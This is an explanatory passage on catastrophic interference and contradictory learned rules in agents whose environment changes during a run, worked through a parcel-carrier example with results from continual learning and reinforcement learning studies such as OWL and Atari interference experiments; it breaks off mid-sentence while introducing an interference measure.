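# Catastrophic interference and contradictory learned rules when an agent's environment changes during a run

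## Rules, regimes and a change during the run

A learning agent is a program that acts, observes the results, and uses them to choose better actions later. Much of what it learns amounts to rules about what works. If the environment changes during a run, some of those rules become wrong, and the agent has to learn new ones that contradict them. Agents that learn in an artificial neural network also risk catastrophic interference (also called catastrophic forgetting), in which later learning abruptly destroys earlier learning in the same network. Several research fields study parts of this problem under different names, including concept drift (for data streams), continual learning (for neural networks) and memory conflict (for agents built on language models).

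### The agent and its rules

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard description of an agent in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. At each step the agent perceives a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to the next state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The action value q(s, a) is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, if the agent takes a in s and then follows its policy.

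Agents built on large language models fit the same loop, except that their weights stay frozen, so anything they learn while working has to be stored in memory. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) represents the choice of action as a draw from π_θ(a | I, o, m), where I is a fixed instruction, o the current observation, m whatever the agent retrieves from its memory, and θ the weights of the model. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which the agent observes, may retrieve from memory, acts, receives feedback, and may update the memory, which then persists into later steps and tasks.

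A rule is a learned link from a situation to an action or a prediction. Its oldest form in artificial intelligence is the production, a precondition joined to an action. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reproduces Newell and Simon's 1972 example of a thermostat with productions such as "temperature below 70° and furnace off → turn on furnace". Most learned rules are less tidy, and many are never written down.

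Take an agent that dispatches parcels for a shop and has learned to send urgent ones by carrier A. That rule could live in any of four places:

- In network weights, the rule is a tendency. Nobody can point to it, because the numbers that produce it also produce the agent's other behaviour.
- In a table of values, it is one cell. If an on-time delivery scores 1 and a failure 0, and each parcel counts as a separate task, the cell for "urgent, carrier A" holds a number near 0.95.
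- In a symbolic rule store, it is an explicit entry. Soar, a long-running architecture that Sumers and colleagues describe, keeps productions in long-term memory and can use reinforcement learning to give more weight to those that turned out well. A recent relative is the system that Shahmansoori (2026) presents in *PRECEPT*, where a language-model agent looks up learned rules in a hash table by exact match on condition codes such as FAST or EURO. Logistics is one of its test domains.
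- As text, it is a sentence like "use carrier A for urgent parcels, it has been reliable", either in the model's context (the text currently in front of it) or in an external file from which the agent retrieves notes.

Where an agent stores what it has learned matters mostly because it determines how precisely that knowledge can be edited. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) says that a language-model agent can revise or version a single record in an external store, whereas an experience that training has spread across weights is hard to locate, date or delete. The advantage of weights is that what they encode needs no retrieval step and may generalise beyond the case it was learned from.

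### Regimes, and the ways they end

A regime is a period in which each action's chance of success in a given situation stays the same. A regime change is the point at which those chances change while the agent keeps running with what it has learned.

In the first regime, carrier A fails on 5% of urgent parcels, meaning that they arrive late or not at all. In the second regime, it fails on 25% of them in the mild version and 95% in the severe version. Both versions make "urgent → carrier A" a stale rule, one that was reliable in an earlier regime and is less reliable now. In the mild version the rule is only partially stale, because it fails five times as often as before but still succeeds three times out of four. Whether the agent should drop it in that version depends on carrier B. If B fails on 10% of urgent parcels, the agent should switch to B. If B fails on 40%, the agent should keep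 using A and correct only its prediction of how often A fails.

Work on data streams provides the most careful definitions of change. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define a concept as a joint probability distribution P(X, Y), where X stands for the observed features of a case and Y for its outcome. A stable period is an interval, longer than some chosen minimum, in which this distribution stays the same. Drift is any change in the distribution, so it includes more than regime changes. If the shop starts receiving more urgent parcels, P(X) changes and so does the concept, but carrier A performs as well as before and no rule becomes outdated. The regime changes only when there is a change in P(Y | X), the chance of each outcome given the case and the action. One of the paper's examples closely resembles the delivery problem. Two products each have a 10%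 defect rate, then one improves to 5% while the other's rate and the mix of products stay the same.

Changes differ in speed. Webb and colleagues count a drift as abrupt if the gap between the end of one stable period and the start of the next is no longer than a limit δ, which the analyst has to choose. Slower changes come in two sorts that the literature often runs together. Carrier A's failure rate might climb steadily through 6%, 7% and 8%. Or the carrier might alternate between its old service and its new one, with the bad days becoming more common. In the second case, if f is the current share of bad days, the overall failure rate is

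(1 − f) × 5% + f × 95%.

With f at two days in nine, this comes to exactly 25%. An agent that sees carrier A fail on a quarter of its parcels therefore can't tell from the average whether the carrier is uniformly mediocre or is excellent but performs very badly on certain days. Terms for these kinds of change vary between papers. Webb and colleagues call the alternating kind "probabilistic drift". *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) reserves "gradual" for it, because the old and new models coexist during the transition, and calls the steady climb "incremental".

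Changes also differ in whether anyone tells the agent about them. Carrier A might send a notice, for example. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that research on transfer learning generally assumes the agent knows where one task ends and the next begins. In the most ambitious form of continual learning, the agent isn't given these boundaries. Without a notice, it can detect a change only through its failures. This is harder for agents with written memories because, as Luo and colleagues describe, outdated knowledge often fails without overt indication, since it still looks relevant to the question. A note recommending carrier A for urgent parcels matches the query "urgent parcel" just as well after the change as before it.

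Changes also differ in extent, which has two parts, scope and magnitude. Scope is the share of situations in which the chances change. It is total if every situation is affected and partial otherwise, as when a new form of fraud appears and the older forms carry on as before. Magnitude is how far the chances move. In their experiments, Webb and colleagues measure it with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. For carrier A's urgent parcels, the move from 5% to 25% has a distance of about 0.21 and the move from 5% to 95% about 0.75. Webb and colleagues suggest that after an abrupt change of minor magnitude it is probably right to refine the existing model, while after a major one it may be best to start afresh. They don't specify the threshold between the two. For an agent with many rules, the advice also needs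 to account for scope, since a major change at carrier A is no reason to relearn how to print labels.

Last, a change can be one-off or recurring. A regime recurs if a later stable period has the same distribution as an earlier one, as with seasons, or with a phone app that its owner uses one way at home and another at work. In the position paper *Towards Reversible Forgetting*, Yash, Roy and Bhattacharjee (2026) illustrate this with a finance example that they did not test experimentally. A risk agent learns its thresholds in a calm market, a crisis makes those thresholds produce too many alerts, and then the market calms and the old thresholds are right again. Similarly, if carrier A fails every December and recovers every January, an agent that deletes its rule in December has to relearn it a month later. Very short regimes raise the same worry. Webb and colleagues mention the one-day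 Cyber Monday sale, and note that a system that adjusts to such a brief change can lose accuracy if it fails to restore its old model afterwards.

In the basic delivery case, the change is abrupt and unannounced, and it affects only carrier A's urgent parcels. Carrier A remains fine for ordinary parcels. The agent does not know whether the old regime will come back.

### What "during the run" adds

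An engineer who learned of the change could train a new agent on parcels sent since then. That agent would have no stale rules, but it would also have no experience from before the change. An agent in the middle of a run keeps its memory, weights and policy when the regime changes, so on the first morning of the new regime it still sends urgent parcels by carrier A.

The agent's designers also cannot avoid the problem by stopping its learning after a while. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning, and dispatching parcels fits that definition as long as carriers keep changing.

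Evidence from the old regime also carries over. Yash and colleagues write the usual memory update as M_{t+1} = M_t ∪ ΔM_t, which adds new entries and removes none. They argue that the result mixes memories the agent acquired under incompatible assumptions. Suppose the agent sent 200 urgent parcels by carrier A in the first regime, with 10 failures, and then sends 20 more in the second. In the severe version, 19 of the 20 fail, but the full record shows only 29 failures in 220, or 13%. In the mild version, 5 of the 20 fail and the record shows 15 in 220, just under 7%, which is hard to tell from the old 5%. Every entry is accurate, but the overall failure rate is misleading because it is calculated as if all the entries came from one regime.

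A change during the run can be understood in two ways, which Khetarpal and colleagues regard as complementary. Either the environment itself depends on time, or it follows fixed laws and something the agent cannot observe has changed, such as a depot closing. That unobserved feature is a hidden context if it determines which rule is right. On the first view the agent needs to keep up with the present, while on the second it could in principle work out which situation it is in.

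### Three problems that look alike

After the change the delivery agent may go wrong in three ways, and people often call all of them "forgetting" or "interference".

The agent may lose old knowledge that is still true. For example, while learning to avoid carrier A for urgent parcels, it might stop using carrier A for ordinary ones or start getting customs forms wrong. This loss is called catastrophic interference, which McCloskey and Cohen first described in 1989.

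The agent may keep old knowledge that is now false, and go on sending urgent parcels by carrier A. Shahmansoori lists this among the limitations of earlier language-model agents, in which "stale rules persist indefinitely". An agent is perseverating when it keeps acting on the old rule even after feedback shows that the rule no longer works. Its memory has lost nothing and, if anything, holds too much. This is why *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) separates harmful forgetting from beneficial forgetting, and why Yash and colleagues want agents to suppress obsolete knowledge deliberately while keeping it recoverable.

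After its environment changes, an agent may hold contradictory rules, which prescribe incompatible actions or predictions for the same observed situation. For example, it may have learned "urgent → carrier A" in the first regime and "urgent → carrier B" in the second. This can happen even if the agent has lost no memories. Both rules can even be true, if carrier A fails only when its depot is closed and neither rule mentions the depot.

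An agent can score well and still have these problems. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) distinguishes forgetting from performance, since a learner can hold outdated beliefs and still do well, or lose knowledge with no immediate effect. It also distinguishes forgetting from a justified change of belief. For example, an agent that replaces "carrier A is reliable" with "carrier A was reliable until March" has changed a belief without losing any knowledge.

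### The stability-plasticity trade-off

An agent should retain what it has learned while learning quickly from new evidence, and the tension between these goals is the stability-plasticity trade-off. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) describes a continuum with a failure at each end. A network constantly forgets when it is too plastic, and when it is too stable, its early learning becomes entrenched and it barely learns new material.

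They also point to a mechanism. In a classic network with sigmoid units, whose outputs run from 0 to 1, training multiplies each unit's error by the slope of the sigmoid, which for an output y is y(1 − y). The slope is 0.25 at y = 0.5, 0.0475 at 0.95, which is roughly what a unit that predicts carrier A's success should output, and about 0.01 at 0.99. So the more firmly the network has learned the rule, the less a given error changes the weights. The Fahlman offset counters this by adding a constant, such as 0.1, to the slope. Mermillod and colleagues found that early learning became entrenched with no offset but not with an offset of 0.1. The entrenched items suffered far less from later learning, so the offset reduced entrenchment but increased interference. However, an earlier study by Ellis and Lambon Ralph found entrenchment even with more plasticity. Mermillod and colleagues suspect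 that the training sets explain the difference.

The trade-off less clearly takes the same form when rules are stored outside the weights, because an agent can rewrite one line in a file without disturbing the others. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* holds that an external store "changes rather than resolves" the dilemma, because an old entry can rank so low in retrieval that the agent effectively loses it, and because stale and conflicting entries make retrieval noisier as the store grows. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) measures plasticity and stability separately, without assuming that a gain in one means an equal loss in the other. It defines plasticity as adopting a valid, lasting update, and stability as keeping an established state when the newer evidence is transient or specific to one context.

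However an agent stores its rules, it has to decide how much evidence of failure justifies dropping one. Carrier A fails on one urgent parcel in twenty even in the good regime, so an agent that drops the rule at the first failure will, on average, drop a good rule after twenty uses. An agent that waits for overwhelming evidence will lose many parcels before it drops a bad rule.

The trade-off also explains why solving the first of the three problems can worsen the second. Methods that protect old knowledge usually protect all of it, because nothing in a weight or an old record marks which parts have stopped being true. Interleaving, a standard protection, trains the network on old examples along with new ones. This works as intended for customs forms. For urgent parcels in the severe version, an even mix of old and new records teaches the network that carrier A fails half the time, which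 was true in neither regime, and every further pass over the old records pulls the estimate back towards how carrier A behaved in the old regime.

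## Why a rule that worked comes to contradict a new one

Suppose that urgent parcels sent by carrier A pass through a local depot, and that the depot was open every day of the first regime. The agent has 200 records of urgent parcels from that time. The rules "urgent → carrier A" and "urgent and depot open → carrier A" fit those records equally well, because they differ only on days when the depot is shut. The agent stores the shorter rule, which leaves out the condition it depends on. When the depot later shuts, urgent parcels need carrier B, and the agent learns "urgent → carrier B". Each rule fits the experience the agent learned it from, but the two contradict each other because neither specifies whether the depot is open.

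### A condition that never varied

Recording the depot's status would not let the agent reliably predict the first failures, but it would help the agent correct its rule afterwards. Suppose the records include the status as a number c, and a simple predictor estimates carrier A's chance of success as wx + vc + b, where x describes the parcel and w, v and b are learned weights. If c is 1 in every record, training can determine the sum v + b but not v and b separately. If an open depot is coded as 0 instead, the gradient for v is the error multiplied by 0, so training never changes v from its starting value. Either way, the prediction for a closed depot is arbitrary. Once failures occur, they all have a different c from the earlier records, so the agent can soon add the depot's status to its rule as a condition. Without c, it could not find this condition, because an old success and a new failure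 would differ only in their outcomes.

That unrecorded status is a hidden context. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, represent it as a variable C whose current value c determines the distribution P(x, y | c) that produces the data. Their example is a recommender system whose user likes different things in different moods, when the system has no access to the mood. While c stays fixed, the agent can only learn P(y | x, c) for that one value, and it has no way to know that its estimate depends on c. When c changes, two things hold together:

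P_t(x) = P_{t+1}(x), but P_t(y | x) ≠ P_{t+1}(y | x).

Lesort and colleagues call this "real concept drift". In the severe version of the delivery case, though, the relation that includes the depot never changed. Carrier A always had a 95% chance of delivering an urgent parcel on time when the depot was open and a 5% chance when it was shut.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) describes a family of environments that have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities and reward functions. At a changepoint, one environment replaces another. The standard proofs that learning converges on the best values assume that these probabilities and reward functions never vary, so the proofs don't apply when a changepoint is possible. Padakandla adds that a fixed policy may no longer be optimal, and that the search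 must include policies that depend on the agent's history. History matters because it may contain evidence about the context that the current observation lacks.

The current observation may contain no such evidence. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that when P(Y | X) changes but P(X) does not, comparing inputs from before and after the change can't reveal it. A detector needs the true labels, which for the shop are the delivery outcomes. In many applications, however, the inputs and their relation to the outcomes change together, according to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020). An agent could then notice that the incoming parcels look different.

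### Why one predictor cannot hold both answers

Consider a learner that gives a single output f for each input. For the input "urgent parcel", let +1 mean that carrier A was the right choice and −1 that carrier B was. A share p of the stored experience has the answer +1 and the rest has −1. The average squared error is

L(f) = p(f − 1)² + (1 − p)(f + 1)².

Its derivative is 2f + 2 − 4p, which is zero at

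f = 2p − 1.

With an even mixture, the best output is 0, which was wrong in both regimes. If the outputs were steering angles, with +1 for a left turn and −1 for a right turn, the learner would drive straight ahead. With any other mixture, the optimum is closer to one answer but farther from the other. The distances are 2(1 − p) and 2p, which always add up to 2.

The lowest achievable error is 4p(1 − p), or 1 for the even mixture, regardless of the size of the network or the number of records. A larger network can represent a more complicated function of x, but any function has only one value at a given x, and the records conflict at a single x. Doubling the number of records in the same proportions leaves p unchanged. Adding only records from the new regime does change p, but any shift in the network's output towards the new regime's answer moves it the same distance away from the old regime's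 answer.

Other training objectives produce other failures. A learner trained on absolute error gives the answer that is correct in the more common regime, which is wrong in the other. A learner that outputs probabilities and trains with cross-entropy settles on the mixture proportion p, so at an even mixture its predictions are no better than chance.

An agent that averages outcomes, instead of labels for the right action, has the same difficulty, which appears as a delay in switching carriers. Suppose it starts from the 200 old records for carrier A and knows that carrier B fails on 10% of urgent parcels. It will prefer carrier A, now the worse choice, until A's overall failure rate passes 10%, which takes about 12 more parcels in the severe version and about 67 in the mild one.

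The same conflict arises in agents that don't use neural networks. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) cite work by Anand and Precup on agents that keep their values in a table. These agents have to overwrite earlier estimates to follow current conditions, and preserving those estimates makes them less accurate now. Meinert and colleagues argue that having room for both estimates doesn't solve the problem, since the learner still has to determine which ones should persist and which should follow current conditions.

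If the learner receives the context c as a second input, it can output +1 for one value and −1 for the other, with no error in either regime. If it has only an imperfect clue, which identifies the regime correctly with probability q, and the two regimes are equally common, the best outputs are 2q − 1 and −(2q − 1), and the remaining error is 4q(1 − q). When q = 0.9, the best outputs are ±0.8 and the error is 0.36, compared with 1 without a clue. Recent outcomes can serve as such a clue, which is why some agents can infer the context during a run.

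### Conflict without forgetting

In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) distinguish this problem from forgetting. They say that tasks interfere destructively when they are incompatible within the same model, such as learning to drive on the left while also learning to drive on the right. They reserve "catastrophic forgetting" for cases where later training overwrites a task that the model could otherwise have kept, and they compare this to learning to drive and then not driving for a long time. Because their "interference" is different from catastrophic interference, "conflict" is a less confusing word for it.

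Rolnick and colleagues also tested whether a learner's trouble comes from forgetting or from conflict between tasks. They took three tasks in simulated 3D environments and trained networks on each task separately, on all three at once, and on one after another in a cycle. If the tasks conflicted, training on all three at once should have hurt performance, but it didn't. On one exploration task, the average score over the whole of training was 29.2 with separate networks, 32.4 with simultaneous training and 18.0 with sequential training. The lower score in sequential training was therefore due to forgetting, and it rose to 31.4 when they mixed replayed old experience with the new. Replay worked so well partly because the old experience did not contradict the new.

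*Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) first illustrates how a new task can contradict a learned rule with a small grid world of four rooms. The agent starts from the same place in both tasks, but the goal is in the room below in one and in the room to the left in the other. The same move from the same square should therefore have a high value in one task and a low value in the other. If experience from both tasks goes into one replay buffer, the buffer holds identical states and actions with different rewards.

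Kessler and colleagues next used images that each contain two handwritten digits. The first task is to name the top-left digit and the second is to name the bottom-right one, so the same image has two correct answers and nothing in it indicates which is wanted. They trained networks with one shared output layer, using two established protections against forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and gradient episodic memory (GEM) uses stored examples to restrict updates that would make earlier tasks worse. The networks still lost almost 100% of the first task. A network with a separate output layer for each task could learn both.

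They generalise this to any two tasks whose inputs cover the same range and whose outputs have different means, with Gaussian noise around them. The combined outputs have two peaks, so a learner that assumes one Gaussian peak will fail. Fitting one Gaussian with a fixed noise level is the same as minimising squared error, so this is the averaging result in another form.

### Separate heads and a bandit

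Kessler and colleagues propose OWL (from "COntinual RL Without ConfLict"), which uses a network with lower layers shared by all tasks and a separate final layer, called a head, for each task. EWC protects the shared layers, and the agent empties its replay buffer whenever a new task begins so that contradictory records never mix.

During testing, nobody tells the agent which task it faces, so it has to choose a head. OWL treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, the standard model of choosing repeatedly among options of unknown worth. Each head i has a score ℓ(i), and at each step the agent draws a head with probability p(i) proportional to exp(ℓ(i)). It acts on that head's advice and updates only that head's score:

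ℓ(i) ← ℓ(i) + η g / p(i).

Here η is a step size, and g is large when the head predicted the result well. In the maze experiments, g comes from the inverse of the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the value the head predicted and the sum of the reward received and the estimated value of what follows. Dividing by p(i) compensates for the agent trying some heads less often.

For the delivery agent, one head would choose carrier A for urgent parcels and predict a 95% success rate, and another would choose B and predict 90%. Once the depot shuts, the first head's predictions are nearly always badly wrong, and the second head's score rises relative to the first's. But while the depot is open, both heads predict well, and because g measures accuracy rather than reward, the scores give little reason to prefer the better carrier. Kessler and colleagues concede a related weakness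 in their preprint. Heads trained on tasks with rarer rewards may have inherently lower errors, and the bandit may then choose them too often.

The first reinforcement learning test of OWL used a pendulum whose target position switched between +90° and −90° every 20,000 steps. An agent with one policy and a shared replay buffer learned to hold the pendulum at 0°. One would expect this from averaging, since the midpoint has the lowest average penalty if the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target. OWL performed almost as well as two separately trained policies, even when it had to identify the target itself.

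The harder tests used small mazes in which the agent sees only its surroundings, so two mazes can look alike at the start. One set had five mazes, each with a single wall that has a gap in it. The other had three of these mazes and two in which the agent needs a key to open a door. Kessler and colleagues enlarged the replay agent's buffer to 4 million steps so that it always held data from every maze. The success rates over ten runs were as follows.

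| Method | Five wall mazes | Three wall mazes, two with keys |
|---|---|---|
| One policy with shared replay | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OWL, told which maze it faces | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| OWL, choosing heads by bandit | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| OWL without EWC, told which maze | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| OWL without EWC, choosing by bandit | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Separate head and separate buffer for each maze | 0.99 | 0.99 |

As the averaging argument predicts, the larger buffer did not fix the single policy, but its results varied widely between runs, with an upper quartile of 0.61 on the wall mazes. The table also shows that forgetting and conflict can occur in the same agent. Separate heads deal with the conflict, but without EWC the shared layers forget, and success on the wall mazes drops from 0.85 to 0.45 even when the agent knows which maze it is in.

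The evidence for the bandit is much weaker than the evidence for the heads, because choosing a head at random at every step also worked well. The bandit did better on the wall mazes with a p-value of 0.06, which Kessler and colleagues call significant although it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. On the mixed set the difference was not significant. OWL also solved up to 40% of 100 mazes that it had never seen, about four times as many as the replay agent (up to six times as many, according to the introduction). Random choice was a strong strategy there too, and Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that the bandit's advantage doesn't carry over to unseen mazes.

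OWL's more serious limit for an agent facing an unannounced change is in training. OWL must be told when a new task begins, because that is when it adds a head and empties the buffer. Nobody tells the delivery agent that the depot has shut, so it would go on training its first head on the new outcomes and overwrite the old rule there. The preprint leaves detecting these boundaries to future work.

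### Later uses of the distinction

Meinert and colleagues use the distinction to diagnose why an agent has got worse at an old task. Later learning may have damaged the ability, or the ability may be intact but the agent can't tell when it applies. They credit OWL's evaluation with separating the two, but criticise the method because it depends on known task boundaries and its network grows with every task. They also describe 3RL, an agent by Caccia and colleagues that uses a recurrent network to summarise recent states, actions and rewards. It infers the task from this summary, so it doesn't need separate heads.

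Other work on replay aims to remove the contradictory records. In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025) object that continual learning usually assumes old data stay valid. When their method detects that a class of images has changed, it replaces the outdated examples of that class in the replay buffer with a few current ones. They report that this performs as well as retraining from scratch on newly labelled data, with far fewer resources. Their experiments change how the members of a class look but do not give the same image opposite labels, so they test a milder problem than the depot's. Deletion would also remove the depot's contradictory records, but the agent would then lack those records when the depot reopens.

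### How rules conflict

Not every clash between rules has a missing condition behind it, and the remedy depends on what does.

Two rules contradict each other when they prescribe opposite actions for the same situation. The agent learned "urgent → carrier A" in the first regime and "urgent → carrier B" in the second. Every urgent parcel triggers both rules, so the averaging result applies in full. The agent can keep both only if it finds the feature that determines when each one applies. Otherwise it has to choose one. A partially stale rule may not lead to a contradiction, since carrier A can become less reliable and still be the better choice.

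**Overlapping scopes.** The agent knows to send urgent parcels with carrier A, and later learns from non-urgent parcels to send island parcels with carrier B. The rules don't conflict until someone sends an urgent parcel to an island, which may take months. The agent can see that this parcel is both urgent and bound for an island, and a single predictor can learn a separate answer for that combination. More data therefore helps, provided that it includes urgent island parcels. Until then, the agent needs a way to decide which rule takes precedence for those parcels, but both rules can stay unchanged for all others.

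**A rule's precondition can become false without the agent noticing.** For example, an agent stores the rule "if the depot is open, send urgent parcels by carrier A" and a note from March that the depot is open. The depot shuts in June, but nobody updates the note. The agent keeps sending urgent parcels by carrier A, they arrive late, and it concludes that carrier B is better for urgent parcels. This seems to contradict the old rule, but that rule is still true. The note is wrong, and the agent can correct it by checking the depot again. If the agent deletes the rule instead, it loses correct knowledge and keeps the false note, which may mislead it again when it applies other rules that depend on the depot.

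## How new learning damages old learning in a neural network

If the same network handles carriers and customs forms, training it on late parcels changes weights that both tasks depend on, so it can lose customs rules that the late parcels don't contradict. Catastrophic interference can happen without contradictory data, although such data may make it much worse.

### What one training step does to an old rule

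Let θ stand for the network's weights, L_old(θ) for its error on old examples that are still true, and L_new(θ) for its error on new examples. Training on the new examples alone moves the weights from θ to θ − η g_new. Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number, and g_new is the gradient of L_new, the direction in which the new error rises fastest. For a small enough step, the old error changes by roughly its own gradient times the step:

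L_old(θ − η g_new) − L_old(θ) ≈ −η (g_old · g_new).

The dot denotes an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the step reduces both errors, and the network has generalised from new cases to old ones. If it is negative, the gradients are opposed and the old error rises. Since L_new is computed without old examples, the training procedure does nothing to prevent such steps.

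This approximation misses the initial damage to a well-trained agent, because once a network fits its old examples perfectly, g_old is zero and the formula predicts no change. The damage then comes from the next term in the expansion, ½η² g_newᵀ H g_new, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_old. This term cannot be negative at a minimum of the old error, so a small first step either leaves the old error unchanged or raises it. After that step, g_old is no longer zero and the first formula applies.

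A predictor with three weights is enough to see this. Its output is the weighted sum of its inputs, and its weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0), which give the old input (1, 1, 0) its correct target of 1. The new input is (0, 1, 1), with target −1. The predictor currently outputs 0.5 for it, which is 1.5 too high. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the input, and a learning rate of 0.5 corrects the prediction in one step:

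(0.5, 0.5, 0) − 0.5 × 1.5 × (0, 1, 1) = (0.5, −0.25, −0.75).

The new prediction is now −1, as it should be, but the old one has fallen from 1 to 0.25 because both inputs use the second weight. The predictor could have fitted both examples with the weights (1, 0, −1), but training on the new example took only that example's error into account.

With half the learning rate, the first step lowers the old prediction to 0.625. The old gradient is then −0.375 × (1, 1, 0), the new one is 0.75 × (0, 1, 1), and their inner product is about −0.28. From the second step on, the gradients oppose each other as the first formula describes.

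For a linear layer the effect has an exact form, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering-Based Weight Orthogonalization for Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derive. A step on a new input s₂ moves the layer's output for an old input s₁ by

−α g₂ (s₂ · s₁),

where α is the learning rate and g₂ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. In the example this is −0.5 × 1.5 × 1 = −0.75. If the inputs are orthogonal, meaning that their inner product is zero, the old output doesn't move.

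One remedy is to remove the part of each update that points along the old inputs. Removing the component of (0, 1, 1) along (1, 1, 0) leaves (−0.5, 0.5, 1), and moving in that direction until the new prediction is correct brings the weights to exactly (1, 0, −1). Ma and colleagues built a version for agents that groups recent inputs into clusters and protects the centre of every cluster except the one the current input belongs to. It improved on earlier methods by 9% in vision-based control tasks, over three random seeds. The protection is exact only for the cluster centres, so outputs for individual old inputs can still shift.

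In a true contradiction, the new example pairs the old input (1, 1, 0) with the target −1 instead of 1. To fit both examples, the first two weights would have to add up to both 1 and −1, which is impossible. At any prediction f between the two targets, the gradients are (f − 1)(1, 1, 0) and (f + 1)(1, 1, 0). These point in opposite directions, so every step that moves the prediction toward one target moves it away from the other. Projection doesn't help, because it removes the part of the new gradient that lies along the old input, which here is the whole gradient. The predictor therefore keeps the outdated rule and cannot learn the new answer.

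### Which old rules are most at risk

The formula for a linear layer explains why similarity between tasks can help or harm learning. The more two inputs overlap, the more training on one changes the output for the other. Whether that helps depends on the targets. If two kinds of parcel look alike to the network and need the same carrier, learning about one improves the output for the other, but if they need different carriers, the damage is greatest. Hiratani's 2024 theoretical analysis, *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, similarly found that when tasks had similar input features but dissimilar mappings from features to outputs, both transfer and retention were badly impaired, even if the tasks were positively correlated.

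After a regime change, this can damage rules that are still true but share features with the stale rule. Suppose a linear predictor has one weight each for "carrier A", "urgent" and "ordinary", and correctly predicts that carrier A has a 95% success rate for both kinds of parcel. It then trains on urgent parcels in the severe version until its prediction for them is 5%. Gradient descent splits this fall of 0.9 equally between the "carrier A" and "urgent" weights. Ordinary parcels share the "carrier A" weight, so their predicted success rate drops from 95% to 50%, although their actual success rate hasn't changed. A customs rule that shares none of these features is unaffected.

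Sending more ordinary parcels with carrier A would correct this, but the agent may not do so. If it now avoids carrier A for everything, it gets no evidence that the prediction is wrong.

### From addition tables to Atari games

McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated catastrophic interference in 1989 by training a small network on 17 addition facts involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, and then on 17 facts involving the number two. After a single pass through the second set, the network did worse on the first. In the first passes, it even did worse on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

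McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment is closer to the problem of contradictory rules. It imitated a study of human memory in which people learned a list of cues and responses, then a second list that paired the same cues with different responses. The network's input included a pattern that indicated which list applied, so no two examples contradicted each other, and a network trained on both lists together learned them both. When the network trained on the second list after the first, it recalled almost none of the first list at a point where people still recalled about half, and it tended to produce answers from the second list instead. A context signal in the input therefore lets a network keep both rules, but sequential training may not find the weights that do so. McCloskey and Cohen tried more hidden units, other learning rates and extra practice on the first list, but none of these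 solved the problem.

Ratcliff found much the same in 1990 with models of recognition memory, in which networks learned patterns one after another and then had to recognise the earlier ones. The networks could lose much of their memory for well-learned items after one round of training on new material, and adding hidden units didn't prevent this. They also got worse at telling studied patterns from unseen ones as they learned more, whereas people usually improve.

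In these experiments, researchers deliberately switched the training material. An agent's training material can also change in a game whose rules stay the same, because the situations it meets depend on how well it plays. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) tested whether such interference explains why agents stop improving. They trained an agent until its score levelled off, copied its network, and started every episode for the copy from the position where the original had got stuck. The copy could learn the later part of the game without damaging the original's knowledge of the earlier part, because the two networks had separate weights.

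In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of linked rooms with rare rewards, the original agent stalled at a score of 6,600, while the second agent, which started with a copy of the original's weights, reached up to 14,500. A version of the second agent that started with random weights also got past the plateau, so the copied weights weren't essential. A lack of exploration didn't cause the plateau, because the original agent's replay buffer already held experience from beyond it.

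The second agent improved on the original in 75% of the games in the full Atari suite, with a median gain of 25%. Both used Rainbow, which combines several improvements to the older deep Q-network (DQN). Training the original for twice as long gave a gain of only 3.3%, and doubling the size of its network gave 7.4%. When the experiment used plain DQN instead of Rainbow, the second agent's median gain was 17%. Part of the second agent's gain may come from its head start, since it never has to replay the opening.

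In a second analysis that avoids this problem, Fedus and colleagues divided games into segments by score, trained on one segment at a time, and measured the temporal-difference error on all the others. In Pong, training on one segment generally reduced the error elsewhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments raised the error on the other four. In Breakout, training on later segments harmed earlier ones more than the reverse.

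### Measuring interference while an agent learns

In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) wanted a measure of interference that works during learning and doesn't require someone to cut the task into segments. Their motivating example has two unconnected rooms, each a 20-by-20 grid. The best route in the first room runs from the top left to the bottom right, and in the second it runs the opposite way. A third of the way through training, they move the agent to the second room. The agent can always see the room's number, so its observations never contradict each other.

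DQN nevertheless completely forgets what it learned in the first room as it trains in the second. A linear agent with tile coding remembers the first room because its features for each room are separate. This is consistent with the inner product, since training on one input cannot change the agent's output for another input that shares no features with it.

The measure builds up from a single update to a whole training run. Let δ(θ) be the temporal-difference error with weights θ. For a state s and action a, the change in accuracy caused by one update is

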